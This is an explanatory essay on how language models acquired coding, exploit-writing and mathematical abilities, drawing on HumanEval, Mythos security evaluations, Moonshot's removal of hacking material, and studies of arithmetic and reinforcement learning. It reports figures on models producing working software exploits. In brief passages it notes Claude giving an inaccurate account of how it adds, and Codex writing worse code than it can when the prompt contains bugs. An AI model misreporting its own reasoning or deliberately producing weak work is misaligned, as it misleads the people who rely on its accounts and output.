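A program can look right and still fail, so Chen and colleagues needed a test that ran the programs. They wrote 164 small problems by hand and called the set HumanEval. They didn't reuse published problems because GitHub already holds solutions to many of them, which the models could have memorised. Each problem gives the model the name of a function (a piece of program that takes an input and returns an output) and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. A computer then runs the code on an average of 7.7 test inputs per problem, and the model gets credit only if the code passes every test.

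One problem is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12. The largest Codex model solved this in 17% of its attempts. It succeeded in 90% of attempts at a problem that only required adding one to every number in a list, and in 0.5% of attempts at one that required unscrambling text.

The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The score, called pass@k, is therefore the probability that at least one of k attempts works. Chen and colleagues had the model make n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

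pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the 200 all fail. If 20 of the 200 work, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. Averaging over all the problems gives the score for the whole test.

The team also tried BLEU, the measure of overlap that Radford and colleagues had used to score GPT-2's French. It was a poor guide, because programs that didn't work often overlapped more with the reference solution than programs that did.

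These are the pass@1 scores:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 type | 12 billion | General text | 0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Mixed text, 8% of it code from GitHub | 11.6% |
| Codex | 12 million | General text, then Python code | 2.0% |
| Codex | 300 million | General text, then Python code | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | General text, then Python code | 28.8% |
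| Codex-S | 12 billion | The same, then practice problems | 37.7% |

The smallest Codex model outscored a general model a thousand times its size. GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI, did about as well as a Codex model one-twentieth its size. On this test, the amount of code in the training text evidently mattered far more than model size.

GPT-3's score of zero on HumanEval is consistent with the simple programs that had excited the researchers, because its ability may have been too weak for the test to detect. HumanEval's problems are harder than the simplest programs, and the version of GPT-3 in this comparison had 12 billion parameters, while the full model had 175 billion.

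Chen and colleagues found that Codex learned faster when it started as a GPT-3 model, but ended up no better than a model that started from random parameters. This surprised them, because they had expected GPT-3's understanding of the English descriptions to help. They suggested that there was so much code to train on that the head start made no difference. Most of Codex's skill seems to have come from training on code, and little from a general command of language.

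The skill was also narrower than a human programmer's. The team made up problems by chaining simple instructions, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra instruction cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can normally program ten.

Training on code also produced unwanted behaviors. When the prompt contained code with subtle mistakes, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt asked for correct code, and the effect was larger in bigger models. Karvonen's chess model likewise played worse after a series of random moves. In both models' training data, a poor start makes a poor continuation more likely, so predicting a poor continuation lowers the loss. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Codex to describe code, and it gave "I just found this function online"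 as one of its descriptions.

### Programming as a target

Codex-S, the last model in the table, shows how quickly developers moved from training models on code to training them on practice problems. To make it, Chen and colleagues gathered about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview-preparation sites and another 40,000 from working software, put them in the same format as HumanEval, and trained Codex on correct solutions. A descendant of Codex went into GitHub Copilot, a commercial tool that suggests code as people type.

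Programming is now one of the main things AI companies sell. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) presented a model built for "agentic" coding, in which the model carries out long tasks by itself, running programs and correcting its own work. Since developers now supply coding examples on purpose and can reward a model for passing software tests, its programming skill is not evidence of an unplanned capability. The evidence that programming skill arose as a by-product comes from GPT-3 and covers only simple programs.

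A developer who trains a system to write good code can also get closely related skills that were not the goal. The most important example so far is software security.

### Two skills in software security

Attackers can use flaws in a program to make it do something it shouldn't allow. Finding a flaw is one skill, and turning it into a working attack, called an exploit, is another. Someone who understands code well enough to repair it already has much of the skill needed to find its flaws.

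At OpenAI, security skills seem to have developed as programming skills did, first as a by-product of other training and then as a goal. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had stronger security skills than any model it had previously released. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first that the company directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Fast Company Middle East. If that is right, the older model's skill at finding flaws came from other training, most likely in programming.

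Anthropic made a bigger claim in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, largely because of its security skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on since-repaired flaws in the Firefox web browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Anthropic graded the worst failure a model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets.

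Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, and that they emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

The word "explicitly" means that a company could truthfully write that sentence if it had never set out to train an attacker but had included some security exercises among thousands of programming tasks. The claim soon lost this qualification in retelling. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, for instance, says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all, which is a stronger claim than Carlini and colleagues made.

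### The case for targeted training

A rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on security tasks, which directly caused the jump. This is speculative and not based on inside information, but the reasoning is sensible.

Larger models and more pretraining usually bring modest gains across many subjects. When a model improves sharply in one subject, the usual cause is that its developers collected data and practice tasks for that subject, as developers had recently done for competition mathematics and programming. Mythos Preview improved most in security, considerably in programming, and less in most other areas.

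Security also suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Models can practise on an enormous amount of public software, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, which is much easier than succeeding. Anthropic already had the equipment for training models on long programming tasks. It also regularly tested its models' security skills as a precaution, so it had exercises it could easily have turned into training tasks.

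Exploits take many steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin the attempt. A general improvement in reliability could therefore produce a huge jump on exploits and a much smaller one on short tasks, which weakens the argument from shape. If an exploit needs 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36%. Codex's trouble with chained instructions was an early example of errors compounding in this way.

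The test results partly fit this. On CyberGym, where a model gets a description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce it, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, a far smaller gap than on the Firefox exploits. The 181 successes were also less varied than they appear. In the version of the Firefox test that Anthropic describes in the system card, nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, but the original score partly measures whether a model can exploit those two flaws.

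Outside evidence points to a similar split. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a clear advance in developing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but less clear evidence of an advance in finding flaws. Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more flaws than before, but they were also spending much more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the AI tools the project already used. Models from several developers were evidently good at finding flaws by then, as one would expect if the skill comes with programming ability.

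### What each account predicts

If Mythos Preview's security skills came from general improvement, a model with similar gains in programming and reasoning should become similarly good at security without any security training. If they came from targeted training, such a model should be worse at security than Mythos Preview, and a weaker model should be able to catch up with enough security training.

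Anthropic has since released a model, Claude Opus 5, that comes close to testing this. In its July 2026 announcement, which Willison quotes, the company says it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks". In the system card, Anthropic attributes whatever security skill the model has to general gains. Quartz (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and reports that Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time in one of Anthropic's tests, close to the 80% for Mythos 5, but produced working exploits for only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

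The results on finding flaws strongly support Anthropic's account, because a model whose developer avoided security training became almost as good at it as the company's best. The results on exploits fit the account less well, because general ability evidently gave Opus 5 only part of the skill needed. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the company's security tests.

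Security training may account for the gap, but so may other differences between the models. Mythos 5 could be more capable in general, and even a small difference in general capability would produce a larger one in exploits, for the reason given above. Anthropic may also have deliberately reduced Opus 5's security skills as well as leaving out security tasks, in which case comparing the two models would exaggerate how much security training contributed to Mythos 5. ITPro quotes the company as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the security skills of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, during training.

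Carlini and colleagues wrote about Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5, although Anthropic rates Mythos 5 only modestly higher at security. Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" security training for Opus 5, but only that it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview for it. The weaker wording suggests that Anthropic did not deliberately avoid such training for Mythos Preview, though it may have had no reason to consider doing so until it had seen what the model could do.

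Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the tasks it used in reinforcement learning and the share that rewarded finding or exploiting flaws. Scores from several points during training would help too. A steady rise while the model practised ordinary programming would favour the general account, while a sharp rise after security tasks were added would count against it. The best evidence would be a second model trained the same way but without any security tasks.

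The system card has none of this. Its description of the training covers public and private data, text generated by other models, and "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make the model a good assistant. It attributes the model's unusually large overall improvement to specific advances by human researchers, but doesn't name them. A better set of practice tasks could be one of them. Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws probably came mostly from general programming skill, but the source of its skill at exploiting them is unclear.

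### Removing the security material

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has published the kind of comparison that Anthropic has not. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking skills before release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training and compared the result with a version trained without those cuts. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) adds that the cuts applied to both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, and that Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general programming skill.

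On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The full training therefore added 57.2 percentage points to K3's score, and the released version kept 47.7 of them, or about five sixths.

That is good evidence that a model can become very capable at this kind of task without much training aimed at it. The targeted material still made a difference. The score dropped by 9.5 points, which means the share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Near the top of a scale, a large difference in skill can produce a small difference in score, so a harder test might have separated the two versions more clearly.

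The comparison with K3 is much less informative than the comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 but received far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The rise from 33.3% to 81% could have come from practice at programming, practice at working through long tasks, or something else in that mixture, and Moonshot's figures don't separate these.

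Another difficulty is that K3.1 Pro shares a base with K3, so whatever K3 learned about security during pretraining would have carried over. Later cuts can't remove that knowledge. The extra reinforcement learning may have taught the model new skills or only made it better at using knowledge it already had. Researchers have studied this question more closely in mathematics.

No filter is likely to catch everything. Ordinary programming text is full of bug reports, repairs and warnings about unsafe code, and a company that removed all of that material would probably end up with a model that was worse at programming. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing a model that pushed the limit of what open models could do in security. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, already scored 85.7%, so cuts that brought K3.1 Pro down to 81% were enough. They don't show how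 low the score would go if a developer removed everything it could.

The result also can't show where Mythos Preview's skills came from, because Anthropic used different data and a different model. It does make Anthropic's account more believable, since it shows that a model can keep most of a high score on exploits without the targeted material. But including that material does add something, so both explanations could be partly right.

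GPT-2 had likewise learned some French despite an attempt to filter French text out of its training data, which surprised Radford and colleagues. Moonshot, by contrast, measured its model's remaining hacking skill before releasing the parameters.

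## Mathematics

GPT-3 could do some arithmetic, and its developers checked whether it had simply memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues wrote ten tests of 2,000 random problems each, in the form "What is 48 plus 76?" They put solved examples in the prompt and gave credit only for exact answers. The full model scored as follows:

| Size of the numbers | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two digits | 100% | 98.9% |
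| Up to three digits | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| Up to four digits | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| Up to five digits | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems only about half the time, and got less than 10% right on every harder arithmetic task.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the team searched its training text for each of the three-digit problems, written either with a plus or minus sign or in words. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search would have missed sums set out in columns, but only an enormous number of those could explain a score of 80%. GPT-3's wrong answers also suggested that it was calculating. Many were what you get by forgetting to carry a 1, a mistake that recalling memorised answers would not produce.

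According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of early experiments, GPT-3 was poor with large numbers but could add 12345678 and 87654321, a pair that people like to type. Across several models, accuracy closely followed how often the numbers in a problem occurred in ordinary text. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically on arithmetic, so its ability to add is a fairly clear by-product, though an uneven one. Researchers have since worked out part of how networks add.

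### Addition by rotation

The best-understood case is a very small network that does modular addition. On a clock, 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. This is addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the main network trained on 30% of them. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 17 comes after 16 or that the numbers go round in a circle.

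A network trained to add numbers first memorised its training sums and only much later got sums it had not seen right, a delay known as grokking. When researchers examined the inside of the trained network, they found that it used trigonometry, representing each number as an angle and adding two numbers by adding their angles.

The ordinary sum of 80 and 50 is 130, so their sum modulo 113 is 17. If a full turn stands for 113, each unit is about 3.19 degrees, which puts 80 at 254.9 degrees and 50 at 159.3 degrees. The two angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17.

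A network can't turn a dial, but it can multiply and add. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

A similar rule holds for the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The cosine is 1 when the two match and smaller otherwise.

With one dial this would be fragile, because 17 and 18 are so close together that their scores hardly differ. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds. Suppose the second one turns 14 times as fast as the first:

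| Possible answer | Score on the slow dial | Score on the fast dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.712 | 1.710 |
| 25 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 1.901 |

The fast dial separates 17 from 18 but barely separates 17 from 25, for which the slow dial works better. Adding more dials makes the numbers easier to distinguish. The networks used between three and eight speeds, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by removing parts of the calculation and checking that accuracy changed as predicted.

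The researchers had trained the network to add, so the addition was planned, but nobody had suggested using rotations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites an experiment in which changing the training settings led networks to solve the same sums by a different method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how the rotations arise from random starting parameters and compares the process to a lottery. Someone could therefore confidently predict that such a network will learn modular addition without knowing which rotations it will use.

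### Addition in language models

A language model has to do much more than add, and its methods for addition are less tidy than those of a network trained only to add. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum from the rough sizes of the two numbers, giving around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

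The part of the model that handles "6 plus 9" was also active on a list of references, where the model had to predict the year of the 36th volume of a journal founded in 1960. The answer is 1995, or 1959 plus 36, though no sum appeared in the text. This is a good example of why next-token prediction rewards a shared procedure. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. People explain addition this way in its training text, but the researchers had found a different method inside the model.

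Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe an even more piecemeal method in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They located the neurons that matter most for arithmetic in four openly available language models and found that each neuron applied a simple rule of thumb. For 226 − 68, one neuron might activate because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raise the probability of every answer in that range. Another might respond to the last digit. The right answer, 158, is the one that the most rules support. This "bag of heuristics", as the researchers called it, accounted for most of the models' accuracy, and it was present from early on in the one model whose training they could follow.

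These accounts overlap more than they seem to. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 8 is responding to one position on a ten-hour clock. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a circle stretched into a coil, and add by rotating it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate pathways for different digit positions, even in models that receive a number like 147 as a single token, without separate digits.

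The ability is real even if the rules are partial. In the same study, four base models answered between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions correctly, which would be unlikely with only a table of memorised sums. People also combine methods. Someone adding 36 and 59 in their head may round 59 up to 60 and then subtract one, and even the school method relies on remembering that 6 and 9 make 15.

Partial rules affect how far the ability extends. A child who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length, but rules that cover results between 150 and 180 don't help with a result of 15 million. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on arithmetic with numbers of up to nine digits. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected a model that did well to have learned general rules, but Gemma-2-2b had not learned them.

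Whether such addition is emergent depends on the definition. Rotation on a few dials meets Krakauer and colleagues' standard better than a loose collection of rules does. The rules fit Bedau's definition better, because when dozens of rules of thumb overlap, the only practical way to find out where the model goes wrong is to run it.

Base models are also weaker evidence of unplanned arithmetic than they used to be. Two of the four in *Modular Arithmetic* belong to Meta's Llama 3 family, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that about a quarter of that family's pretraining tokens were mathematical and reasoning text. The two models had not been fine-tuned to add, but Meta had chosen pretraining text that would help. GPT-3's arithmetic is clearer evidence, though its abilities fell well short of serious mathematics. The 2023 survey reports that models of that kind solved fewer than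 10% of competition problems, even after extra training on them.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A model can work towards an answer in steps by writing out its working. Each line becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so it can handle large numbers a digit at a time, using rules that are reliable only for small ones. The hard part is getting a model to write working that leads to right answers. Developers do this with reinforcement learning, which suits mathematics for the same reason it suits software security.

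*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes an unusually clear example. The company's R1 model went through several kinds of post-training, but R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without any worked solutions to imitate. The prompt asked R1-Zero to write its reasoning and then its answer. A simple program rewarded it for correct final answers, for code that passed its tests, and for keeping to the format, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

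For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and training compares them with one another. If r is the reward for one attempt, the quantity that decides how strongly to reinforce it is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, and 4 are right and earn a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes every token of the right attempts somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. It reinforces each right attempt more strongly when fewer attempts in the group are right.

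DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although no reward depended on length. It increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches. In one solution it stopped in the middle of the algebra, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. Nobody had programmed this self-checking or shown the model examples of it during reinforcement learning. The training was meant to produce skill at competition problems, and self-checking emerged as an unplanned means to that skill, much like box riding in the hide-and-seek game. The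 model also developed less welcome habits, such as switching between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution.

The self-checking may not have come from reinforcement learning, though. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the base model behind R1-Zero already checked its own work at times before it was trained with any reward. They also found a flaw in the training formula that makes long answers longer, particularly wrong ones, so part of the growth in length may be unrelated to careful thinking.

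A small experiment by Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning makes self-checking common only in models that already do it sometimes. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, they applied the same reinforcement learning to two models of equal size, on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Alibaba's Qwen improved far more than Llama. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked fairly often, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first gave Llama some examples of these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

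### Whether reward creates ability or draws it out

Reinforcement learning may only make more reliable the mathematical abilities that a model already gained in pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for this view. It compared base models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained versions were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With enough attempts, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

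An invented case shows how this can happen. Each model faces two problems and gets the following chance of success per attempt:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more useful, but the model now uses one style of solution and no longer makes the rare attempt that would have solved the second problem. Pass@256 measures the range of answers a model will produce at least occasionally, but not whether anyone could use them, since a person with 256 different answers and no answer key is hardly better off.

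Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds can also reward luck. Someone guessing AIME answers at random would be right about once in 1,000 tries, but would have a 23% chance of at least one success in 256. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand to guard against this. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) went further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counting an attempt only if another language model judged the reasoning correct and the answer was right. On AIME problems, the trained model then stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed. The base model had evidently been reaching many of its right answers through bad arguments. This result depends on how well the judge can spot a bad argument, but it removes much of the reason to think that the base model overtakes the trained one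 on AIME when given enough attempts.

Other researchers replied by looking for tasks where the base model fails completely. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model did well on some puzzles that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and smaller in mathematics, on which the base model had already been trained heavily.

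Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a cleaner test out of made-up operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names so that the model couldn't have seen them in pretraining. They first taught the model each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model went on to solve problems with longer chains than any it had practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The model did learn something new through reinforcement learning here, namely how to combine skills it already had.

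The training formula may explain why both sides can find evidence. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so A is zero and the model learns nothing. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, that happens in about 98% of groups of 16. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs some initial success, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But if practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 1 in 20, more than half of the groups contain a success, and the model can start learning from problems that were previously of little use. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found this pattern in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, where they controlled everything the model trained on. Reinforcement learning extended the model's range when the practice problems were at the edge of its ability, and mostly sharpened existing skills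 when they were easier.

For long arguments, the distinction between creating a skill and drawing it out almost disappears, because errors compound as they do in software exploits. A model that gets each step of a 200-step proof right 90% of the time will complete it about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises that rate to 99%, the model will succeed about 13% of the time. Nobody would have got the proof from the earlier model, although one could say that training had only drawn the skill out, since each step was already within the model's range.

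### Research mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, was meant to stay difficult for years. Its hardest problems, called Tier 4, resemble research but have definite answers that a program can check. The best model scored about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

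By then, models were also solving problems whose answers nobody knew. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and Erdős found a finer grid that does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than his, so that for any positive ε the number of pairs would grow no faster than n^(1+ε). The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ could be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) explains that Erdős's grid can be described using numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The proof replaces these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries. Specialists knew those systems well but had not expected them to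 help with a question about points in the plane.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for determining whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked it as by far the most important proof AI had produced.

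In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. Of these, 63% were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

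People contributed very different amounts to these results, so some results show more than others about a model's own ability. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of its model together. Staff assigned groups of copies to different versions of the problem, moved more onto it when a related question was solved, and passed useful ideas between groups. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and steered it towards the right setting, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The October results are the best evidence of what OpenAI's model can do without expert guidance, because most of them came from one prompt to one agent, as *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing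 as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

### Whether anyone trained for it

OpenAI has said the most about training when discussing two earlier results. One came in July 2025, when an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by Willison, wrote that the system was not "an IMO-specific model" but a reasoning model with new general-purpose techniques. According to The Decoder, his colleague Alexander Wei credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and more computing time per answer.

 

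The Decoder reports that OpenAI had optimised the model "very little" for the contest. By contrast, Google DeepMind had built AlphaGeometry for geometry problems.

OpenAI wrote that the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was a general-purpose reasoning model "rather than … a system trained specifically for mathematics", and that nobody had aimed it at that problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning.

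These statements rule out a specialist system, but not a general one trained on a very large number of mathematics problems, and R1-Zero shows how effective such training is. OpenAI was plainly interested in mathematical ability. Wei told Scientific American that he belonged to an OpenAI team called MathGen, and that the team had wanted to make "a mad dash" for the Olympiad after seeing its results improve. OpenAI had also commissioned the original FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI.

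The companies have disclosed less about the systems behind the autumn results. OpenAI says it had been training the Navier–Stokes model since August 28 and that the model's scores on the company's benchmarks, "including mathematics", were unprecedented, but it doesn't describe the training tasks. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used OpenAI's Codex while working on closely related problems. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see that work before it was released. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

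In August, Anthropic announced a mathematical result that it called "the unintended byproduct" of a request to Claude. Jarred Sumner, a member of its staff who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis puts them, up from 41.6%. The announcement doesn't discuss how Anthropic trained the model, so it leaves open whether the skill behind the proof was a by-product of training.

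The subjects in which models improve provide indirect evidence about whether their mathematical ability is a side effect of general training. If it were, one might expect similar progress in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. Williams raises the possibility that the skill needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so a model could prove it and still struggle to plan a wedding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy observed in 2025 that reasoning models advance fastest where results are clearly verifiable. Developers can also give rewards most easily in those fields. This evidence is inconclusive, because a model can also check its work as it goes, by running code or testing a claim against examples, which would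 favour the same fields however it was trained.

Some mathematical skill can come from training on something else. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model invent small programming puzzles and rewarded it for solving them, checking its answers by running the code. The reinforcement learning included no mathematics problems, yet one 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 15.2 percentage points across several mathematics tests. It started from a Qwen model whose pretraining was rich in mathematics, so the reinforcement learning may have drawn out existing skill rather than created it. Moonshot tested hacking by comparing two versions of a leading model that differed only in whether their training included it. No laboratory has published a similar comparison for research-level mathematics.

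It would be a mistake to call research-level mathematics as a whole an unplanned capability, because developers had it in mind, chose tests for it, and very probably chose data and rewards for it too. The unplanned part is more specific. No one seems to have trained a model to apply number theory to a question about points in the plane, just as no one showed R1-Zero how to check its own algebra. The level of ability was also higher than OpenAI was aiming for when it set its agents to work on the Millennium problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

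## Whether new abilities appear suddenly

The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored under 10% on three-digit addition, while the full 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. Jumps like this gave "emergent" its usual meaning in machine learning today. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Scores stay near the level of random guessing up to some model size and then rise well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would wrongly predict that larger ones also fail.

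"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes three-digit arithmetic and TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3, in its list of tasks that only larger models can do. DeepMind's Gopher models did no better than chance on TruthfulQA until the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above it. The list also includes Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 still did no better than chance on this test with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the design of the network or its training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general kind, later beat chance with 540 billion.

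The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 was close to chance, a smaller model, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, did better than chance, possibly because Google had trained it on better data.

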